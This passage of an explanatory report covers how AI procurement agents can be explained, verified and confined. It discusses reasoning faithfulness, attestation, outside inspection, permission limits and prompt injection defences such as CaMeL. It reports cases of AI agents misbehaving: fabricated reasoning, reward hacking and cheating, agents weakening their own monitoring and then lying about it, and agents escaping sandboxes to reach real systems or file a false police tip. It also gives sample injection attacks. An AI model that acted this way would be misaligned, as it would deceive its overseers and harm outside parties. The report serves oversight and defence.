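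In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and called this good news. But by September, its system card for Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and had more control over its reasoning.

The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's output. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it helped monitors predict unsafe answers from other models. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a model like Astra.

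The maths result is the most relevant one for the procurement agent. A buyer can compare three quotes on price, delivery and warranty in a few minutes. Purchasing is a different task from solving maths problems, but a current model can quite possibly rank the quotes without writing anything down. If so, the reasoning it does write may have had little to do with the ranking.

### Replaying a decision

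The temperature setting controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same text, but in practice the text often varies.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

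A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The manufacturer's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Usually the difference is far too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that one.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The team then rewrote the core calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical.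 In a speed test on a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Later work reduced the slowdown and removed further sources of variation. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, reported an average slowdown of about 34%. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extended the approach to cases where the number of chips sharing a model changes.

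Exact replay of a model's output is therefore an enforced property for anyone who controls the model and the machines. To replay a whole agent run, the company also has to store the exact model version, the prompt, and the random seed if the temperature is above zero. It has to store every tool result too, because the vendors' web pages may have changed since the run. A manufacturer that rents a closed model over the internet can do most of this only if the provider offers it.

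A successful replay confirms to an auditor that the recorded inputs are enough to produce the ranking, and replaying could also reveal that someone has since swapped the model. However, it does not explain why the model produced that ranking. If the model ranks whichever quote is listed first at the top, it will do so again in every replay.

Replay can even hide the role of chance in a decision. Suppose that with different random seeds, the agent would put B first in 58 of 100 runs and C first in the other 42. C then lost partly by chance, but a replay with the original seed puts B first every time and makes the decision look much firmer than it was.

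### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find the causes of an agent's actions in the model's internal calculations. One of their main tools is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to a particular output. They check the graph by suppressing a feature in the model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Barez and colleagues describe two cases from Anthropic's work. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. In the other, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate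 value to fit.

Such a graph can show that a stated reason is false, which reading the text alone cannot do. A complete account of a decision is much further off. Reviews from autumn 2026 still use these short problems from 2025 as their examples. Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. The procurement agent may have read fifty pages of quotes and emails over thirty steps. An analyst also needs access to the model's weights, which neither the manufacturer nor the software company has if the model is closed.

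Simpler measurements scale better, such as probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of a particular concept. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* found that fabricated explanations align with internal patterns associated with sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Such a measurement could mark a stated reason as suspect, but it is an estimate and doesn't reveal the real reason.

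For a single agent decision, then, the claim that the stated reason was the real and complete one remains unimplemented.

### Useful evidence or a misleading explanation

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring visible reasoning is promising enough to be worth protecting, although it misses some misbehaviour, as every other known oversight method does. Later evidence mostly supports this. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning outperform those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. In September 2026 Korbak, by then at OpenAI, wrote that this monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

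Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text should not count as an explanation without further verification. It persuades people whether or not it is faithful, and they worry that developers already rely on it too much. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and about 22% had main claims that depended on treating the text as an account of a model's real computation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) adds that if correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, then the reasoning is not straightforward evidence of how the model reached them.

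The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using the text for monitoring, and Korbak and colleagues don't claim it is complete. They differ mostly in the use they have in mind, since monitoring looks for patterns across many runs and an explanation has to be right about one particular run.

Suppose a flaw makes the agent favour the first quote and has affected 200 rankings. If the reasoning mentions the order in 25% of them, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used, an engineer has about 50 traces that reveal the flaw, which is plenty. Vendor C has only one trace. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the order of the quotes decided its case, a trace that doesn't mention the order lowers that chance only to about 8%. A trace that does mention it would be much stronger evidence, so reasoning is more useful for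 showing that a flaw affected a decision than for ruling that out.

One argument for trusting the text is that a model has to write down its steps when a task is hard enough. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes this argument and distinguishes the steps a model took from its reasons for giving a certain answer. An agent might need to write out a long calculation of delivery costs, and an auditor could follow every step without learning why the agent gave delivery so much weight, which is what Vendor C is asking.

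In practice, the manufacturer may also never see the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) checked vendors' documentation in May and found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the raw text, while some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary written by a model adds another step at which the real reason can get lost.

### What to tell the rejected supplier

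The manufacturer could send vendor C the agent's reasoning that the warranty was too short. This may work well as a justification, because C can reply that its quote offers 24 months on page 3, and a manager can check this without knowing anything about the model. But the same reasoning is weak evidence of what caused the agent's decision.

The manufacturer can get better evidence by rerunning the comparison with one thing changed. It keeps the recorded quotes, changes C's warranty from 12 months to 24 and runs the comparison 100 times with different seeds. If C now comes first in 80 runs instead of 20, the warranty mattered a lot. The manufacturer then restores the warranty and shuffles the order of the quotes. If that also moves C up, the explanation in the letter about the warranty was at best incomplete.

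This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested, and it needs neither faithful reasoning nor access to the weights. But it tests only the factors someone thinks of, and it can miss a real cause. If C's warranty and its delivery date were each enough to put it last, changing either one alone would leave C last, and both would look irrelevant.

The more reliable solution is to have an ordinary program rank the quotes. The model only extracts the price, delivery date and warranty from each quote, and the program computes a score from weights that the manufacturer has published, say 60% for price and 20% each for the other two. The same short calculation then serves as the causal account, the justification and the replay of the scoring step, and C can check it by hand. The model may still misread a figure, but C can spot that too if the manufacturer sends it the extracted figures.

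This design gives up some of what makes an agent useful, because a fixed formula can't account for an unusual offer, such as a vendor's proposal to repair the old valves instead. People also have to choose the weights and judge whether they are fair to suppliers. The formula doesn't cover the agent's earlier choices either. If the agent decided during its web search not to contact vendor D, D has no score, and the reason it was left out is as hard to establish as before.

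## Verifiability: proving to outsiders that the controls ran

A control is verifiable if an outsider can check that it ran without having to trust the party that runs it. The manufacturer can read its logs, rerun its comparisons and test its gate, but its vendors can't. Suppose vendor B will quote its best price only if the manufacturer's agent passes every outgoing email through a filter that blocks other vendors' prices. The manufacturer says it does, but vendor B sees only what the manufacturer chooses to show. A regulator or an insurer would often be in the same position.

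### Statements, evidence and proofs

Vendor B could simply accept the manufacturer's statement. A false statement might lead to a lawsuit, but only if someone found out.

It could also ask for evidence, such as the filter's log. But the manufacturer selects the entries and holds the key that signs them. Oswal and Cadeddu let customers check an exported log with a separate tool that doesn't contact their company's systems. An export can still be incomplete, and they admit that theirs once defaulted to a reassuring answer when the system could not determine whether the records were complete.

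A proof is stronger. It is a piece of data that vendor B checks on its own computer. Unless the manufacturer broke the underlying cryptography or hardware, it could have produced the proof only if a particular program had run. But a proof covers only an exact claim, such as "this program turned this input into this output".

### How remote attestation works

The cheapest proofs come from special hardware. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the computer's operator should not be able to read or change. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running inside it. For the email filter, it takes six steps:

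1. The manufacturer publishes the filter's code. Anyone can build the program from it and compute its hash.
2. The manufacturer loads the program into an enclave, and the hardware computes the same kind of hash, called a measurement.
3. The agent writes an email, and the program filters it.
4. The program computes a second hash, d = H(x, r), where x is the input and r is the email that passed.
5. The hardware signs the measurement and d with a private key that the manufacturer cannot extract. A chain of certificates links this key to the hardware maker or cloud provider.
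6. Vendor B checks the signature and the certificates, compares the measurement with the published value, and recomputes d from the texts it has. If it has only the email, the program can use H(r) instead.

The measurement would differ if the manufacturer changed one line of the filter, and d would not match if the manufacturer attached an old attestation to a new email.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

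Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built this for agents in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Most of the team works at Sahara AI, which published the code. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or tool calls. They put an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything entering and leaving the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads the agent as a secret input, so users can verify the guardrail without seeing the developer's prompts.

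The team ran OpenClaw agents in an Amazon cloud enclave and simulated three attacks: changing the guardrail's code, the attestation, and the response shown to the user. Verification caught all 210 attempts. The enclave increased response times by 34% on average. An attestation took about 100 milliseconds to create and 5 milliseconds to check. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but still only about $140 a month instead of $8.

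To rely on the proof, users have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. The wrapper must also have no flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. The language model ran outside the enclave, behind an ordinary online interface, so the attestation covers how the wrapper called the model but not what happened on the provider's servers.

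A valid proof also doesn't show that the guardrail is effective. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, caught 54% of the unsafe examples in a set of chatbot conversations. The other 46% would have passed with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked them. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can also practise against it until harmful text gets through. The paper therefore warns against advertising the system as proof of safety.

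Vendor B's filter has the same weakness. If B quotes €42 and the agent therefore emails vendor A asking for €41, the email doesn't contain B's price, so it would pass with a valid attestation.

The proof also doesn't show that every email went through the filter. Vendor B gets attestations for the emails it receives, but the leak it fears would be in an email to vendor A, who has no reason to complain. The manufacturer could keep the password to its email account only inside the enclave, so that nothing leaves that account unfiltered, but it could still have a second account, or a second agent on an ordinary server. Attestation of a program on one machine can't rule out another program running elsewhere.

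Purchase orders are easier, because an order needs the vendor's cooperation to take effect. If vendors reject every order without a valid attestation from the manufacturer's spending gate, an order that bypasses the gate has no effect. Outsiders can therefore enforce complete mediation themselves when an action needs their cooperation. No known mechanism gives them the same assurance about actions that don't involve them, such as reading a file or writing to a competitor.

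### Proving how a model scored

A regulator might want proof that the model behind an agent passed a safety test. This is hard to provide when the developer won't share the model's weights and the auditor won't share the test questions, because the developer could use them to train the model to pass. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both sides encrypt their material and send it to an enclave. The enclave runs the test, releases a single combined result, and signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that it has loaded the same model and signs its reply to confirm this.

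This proves that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test, and that a given reply came from that model, but not that the test was good or that the model didn't deliberately underperform. The score also covers only the model, while an agent built on it has tools, memory and prompts that the test may not have included.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip (GPU). The model had to be compressed to fit, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test instead of 58.9%. By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12). The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues did not test GPUs that support enclaves, but they expect an overhead of perhaps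 five times on them.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. To prove which model wrote a reply, the provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The provider then runs the model and expresses the calculation as a large system of equations, which hold only if every step was correct. Finally, it computes a proof that the equations hold for the committed weights. The user can check this proof with far less work than running the model, and a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing.

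The calculations in a large model made this impractical for years. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype, FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It addresses a problem that any buyer of a model has, namely that a reseller could secretly substitute a cheaper one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token:

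| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Overhead per GPU compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

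If the procurement agent's model processed 200,000 tokens in a run, proving the whole run at that rate would take one GPU about half an hour. That could be worthwhile for a disputed million-euro contract but not for every valve order. A simple gate that compares an amount with a limit needs only a handful of operations, so proving that step takes very little computation compared with proving a model's output.

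The team also used the proof checker Lean to prove that its protocol accepts only true claims. The proof doesn't show that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The commitment fixes a set of weights but doesn't show that they are the right ones. Anyone can check this for a public model, but users of a closed model learn only that the same model is answering as before. To learn anything else about it, they need an audit like Schnabl and colleagues'.

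### Spot checks by recomputation

An outsider can also rerun a random sample of the work. If the software company swaps in a cheaper model for 1% of replies, an auditor who reruns 300 replies chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of the swapped ones, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. Rerunning 300 of 10,000 replies adds only 3% to the computing bill. But if the company cheated on just one of the 10,000, the same sample would include it only 3% of the time, so spot checks will probably miss cheating that is rare, even when it is important.

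The company must give the auditor hashes of all the model's replies before it learns which ones the auditor will check. The auditor needs the inputs and the weights to regenerate those replies, and the model has to run deterministically, or a harmless rounding difference will look like fraud. If the model is closed, the company must either give the auditor the weights or have the replies regenerated in a secure enclave.

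Rules written as ordinary programs are much easier to recompute. Kroehl proposes this for marketplaces that decide which agents to admit. The data behind the decision would be public, and anyone could apply the published rules to it to check whether the operator had followed them. The manufacturer could do the same for its €10,000 limit if it were willing to show an auditor the orders.

### Inspection by people

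All these methods need a precise claim to check, and developers rarely make one about safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Until such claims and methods exist, people have to look at the evidence and form a judgment.

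On 14 October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published a proposal for assessing alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. METR asks AI developers for access to internal transcripts, model checkpoints and token throughput. Transcripts show what agents did on real work inside the company. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, so an evaluator can test whether training removed a bad tendency or only taught the model to hide it. Token throughput is the amount of text the company's models process. A log alone cannot show whether it is complete, but an inspector could compare throughput with the transcripts and notice if a large share of the activity was missing.

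METR had already run a pilot early in the year. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the day after METR's proposal, later announced that a METR team was getting much closer access, similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact sensitive findings.

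An earlier review had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but neither did so nor redacted anything.

The first results under the closer arrangement, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not alignment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR was able to publish this disagreement, which is some evidence of its independence. It relies on donations, although its website says that AI companies have also given it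 access and tokens for its work.

Readers cannot check the judgment themselves, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and to describe the important ones. With this kind of inspection, the public has to trust the inspector instead of the company. This is an improvement if the inspector is competent and independent, but the inspector's statement is not proof.

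Few companies get even this much scrutiny. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documented 30 agents and found that most of their developers disclosed little about safety. Some may have run good tests and kept the results private, but a buyer can't tell. The software company that sells the procurement agent is probably more like these developers than like a company with six evaluators in its offices.

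### Secrecy, privacy and dependence on chip makers

Companies' objection that verification would expose trade secrets is weak for narrow claims, because enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can keep prompts and weights hidden. It is stronger against inspection by people, who may need to see almost everything. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. An inspector under a duty of confidentiality can see such material and publish only the conclusions, but then other experts can't examine the reasoning. Requiring the inspector to report what kind of evidence is missing, as METR did, at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

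User privacy raises a similar problem, since transcripts can contain customers' emails or employees' private remarks. An enclave could search the transcripts and release only a total, such as the number of orders above €10,000 without a director's signature. This works when the auditor knows what to ask, but an auditor looking for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of has to read some transcripts. Starting with transcripts from a company's internal use of agents, and removing names before anyone reads them, would reduce the intrusion but not eliminate it.

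The most serious objection to attestation is that it depends on hardware makers. Both prototypes rely on Amazon, so if Amazon also sold the agent, it would nearly be vouching for itself. Researchers have also broken enclaves in several ways, some requiring physical access to the machine. An attestation covers the hardware's firmware, so verifiers can reject versions with known flaws, but that doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows.

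Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers and letting each party choose which to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave would expose the model and the test questions. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they require roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing. For an order of valves, trusting the chip maker is reasonable, since hardly anyone would attack a processor to hide a €16,400 purchase. It is much less reasonable when the operator keeps the machine in its own building and has much to gain from a forged result.

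## Permission limits: confining what an agent can do

An attestation can prove to vendor B that the manufacturer's spending gate ran, but not that the gate limits the agent enough. Whether it does depends on controllability, the extent to which people can keep an agent's behaviour within bounds they set.

Controllability consists of the abilities to confine, supervise and stop an agent. Confining it means deciding in advance which actions it can take. Supervising it means following its work and approving or correcting particular actions. Stopping it means interrupting a run and, where possible, undoing its effects. A company can have any of these abilities without the others. For example, a manager who watches every step may have no way to stop the run. Confinement works even when nobody is watching, because an agent with no access to payments can't pay anyone. This makes it especially useful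 for agents that act faster than people can read.

Companies have five main ways to confine an agent, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest: instructions in the prompt, classifiers that judge actions, restrictions on tools and credentials, sandboxes, and designs that track where data came from.

### Instructions in the prompt

A prompt instruction such as "write only to approved vendors" does not block any action, so it limits the agent only as far as the model follows it.

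Obedience varies widely between models. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks through reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

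Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the results, including the highest rates, which come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
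| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for two of Google's models differ almost eightfold, so a software company that moves its agent to another model could make it far less obedient without changing the prompt. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, about eight of every 1,000 purchases would involve cheating, although a test designed to reveal cheating probably offers more opportunities for it than ordering valves does. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

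Stricter prompts reduce cheating, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security firm Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the harshest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the prompt increased cheating in four models. Hacking tasks reward looking for loopholes, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in purchasing.

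Counting violations is difficult. UK AISI uses a language model to search each run for actions that the rules prohibit, and treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor can miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants detectable loopholes in its tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent has used one. This count is more reliable but covers only the planted loopholes.

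### Classifiers and rule languages

A classifier is a model that judges whether a proposed action is harmful. Unlike a prompt, it can trigger a block, but it can also be wrong. Koch summarises some early results. In the WebGuard study, leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. ToolSafe, which checks each step, reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, and agents completed about 10% more of their ordinary tasks. Both results are from older models, so they are weak evidence of what a current classifier can do.

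Most newer tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email or web page so that the model will treat it as an instruction. The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and office work, and several hundred test cases that pair a task with an attack. It measures how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

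Rule languages replace the classifier's judgment with conditions that a program can check. AgentSpec lets developers write runtime constraints for an individual agent, and Progent, a later system, lets them specify which tools an agent may use and with which arguments. The program applies these rules exactly, so the main risk is that they don't cover an attack. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a comparison in which at least 20 of 629 attacks succeeded against Progent and the agent running under it completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks.

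Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, combine rules with a model. Suppose the employee asks the procurement agent to pay the invoice in a certain file, and a hidden instruction elsewhere gives a different bank account. The agent would still call the right tool with the right amount, so a check of the tool's name would find nothing wrong. ToolFence works in three steps:

1. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model turns the employee's request into a list of permissions. Each states the tool, the budget and where each argument must come from, so the account number has to come from that invoice.
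2. An ordinary program compares every proposed call with the list.
3. If the agent needs a permission that is missing from the list, a separate model decides whether the request justifies adding it.

With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 2 percentage points. The program enforces the list strictly, but models write and extend the list, so it is only an estimate of what the employee wanted.

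### Restricting tools and credentials

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. The procurement agent could have read-only access to the supplier database, no access to payments, and a mailbox that can send only to approved vendors. These restrictions hold even if an attacker fully controls the model.

Koch argues that filtering actions at runtime usually can't make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools. The check for approved vendors, for example, is much easier to enforce if the agent has only procurement tools.

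The program that enforces the restrictions also has to be reliable. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) uses seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, to enforce them. The agent runs in an isolated compartment and can reach a tool only through a channel the kernel has granted it. One test replaces the agent with a script an attacker controls completely. This is a good test of a permission limit because the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists manipulation.

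Two cases at OpenAI show why permission limits should also stop agents from changing their own safeguards. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A company can restrict access without knowing the cause, and an agent whose credentials don't let it change the monitoring can't do so even if it misreads an instruction.

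Least privilege can't remove access that the task requires, so the procurement agent must still be able to read vendors' quotes and write to vendors.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox suits agents that write and run code, because it limits which files, programs and network addresses their scripts can reach. How well it works depends on how it is configured.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which confinement failed. Claude models were taking part in hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

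Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It later found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts it had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, but found no others of similar severity.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The security failure is much easier to fix. Before each run, a simple program inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside address, and the run can start only if the attempt fails.

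In other cases, the agent needs internet access to do its work. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier incidents.

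In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false police tip in July to a Philadelphia website about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to report the tip, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents further actions on outside websites as long as the block works, but it also rules out any evaluation that needs the live web. A narrower limit could let an agent read public pages but not submit forms. That boundary is hard to draw, though, because some websites change data in response to an ordinary page request.

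### How CaMeL tracks data

The procurement agent can't avoid reading text from strangers, so a dishonest vendor can always put instructions in front of it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to keep such text from choosing the agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. CaMeL divides the agent between two language models and an ordinary program called the interpreter:

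1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a complete plan as a short program before anyone opens a quote.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from a quote, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return values, such as a price or a delivery date.
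4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a rule examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

For the valves, a simplified plan might be:

```
quotes = read_quotes("valves")
offers = extract(quotes, ["vendor", "price", "delivery"])
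best   = cheapest(offers, deliver_by="1 March")
draft_order(vendor=best.vendor, quantity=400)
```

Suppose vendor B's quote contains a hidden instruction to order 4,000 valves. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this instruction also chooses the next action. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads it, and the quantity in the plan remains 400. The instruction also can't add a step, such as an email to a stranger, because the plan already exists. This guarantee, called control-flow integrity, is an enforced property because it holds even if the quarantined model follows the hidden instruction.

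The hidden text can still corrupt values. It could make the quarantined model report B's price as €1, so that B wins. The labels limit the damage, since a rule can require the bank account for a payment to come from the supplier database and never from an email. Another rule can keep vendor A's price from B. If the agent calculates a counteroffer of €41 from A's quote of €42, the result inherits A's label, and the interpreter blocks the agent from sending it to B.

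The rules are essential. Garby, Gordon and Sands's *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the rules switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

*SecureClaw* found a similar trade-off. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran CaMeL with five models on part of the same benchmark. At most 1.8% of attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 26% to 53% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL's results depend partly on how well a team adapts it to the benchmark, and SecureClaw's developers had a reason to prefer their own system.

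One of the two known gaps in CaMeL's labels is a flaw in the interpreter. Suppose an agent plans to request a 3% discount from vendor B, or 8% if vendor A's quote is below €42. If A quotes €45, the request stays at 3%, and the interpreter may still label that figure as unrelated to A's quote. Yet a vendor who knew the plan could infer from the 3% that A's price was not below €42. Better tracking of such dependencies could fix this.

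The other gap is more fundamental. If the employee says "pay whatever this invoice says" and an attacker wrote the invoice, paying the attacker is what the employee asked for. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems fail on the same few cases of this kind, and describes them as a general limit of data tracking. The labels show where an account number came from, but not whether the employee was right to trust that source.

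### Extending CaMeL

CaMeL protects a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) finds that this protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another, even if both use CaMeL. For example, the main agent might include text from a vendor's email in its instructions to a sub-agent. The sub-agent treats the whole message as a trusted request, so its privileged model reads anything an attacker has put in the email. The paper's version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool.

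The researchers tested five models on 949 attack cases each. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. These tests used no rules on labels, so they measure only the protection of the plan. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped design CaMeL and works at AI Sequrity Company.

Newer models may still need such a design, even though GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without it. Attacks on an unprotected GPT-4.1 succeeded in 36.1% of cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, while real attackers adapt, and participants in a large public competition found successful attacks against every leading model tested. GPT-5.5's score is therefore an estimate for known attacks, whereas CaMeL's guarantee for the plan doesn't depend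 on the wording of the attack.

Because the plan is complete before the agent acts, CaMeLoT can use a program to check every path through it in advance. The program can reject a plan if some path pays a vendor without later requesting a confirmation. A gate that checks one action at a time can't do this. The program then reports the path that broke the rule to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. The check can also reject a safe plan, because it simplifies loops. It shows only that the plan contains the request, not that the vendor will answer.

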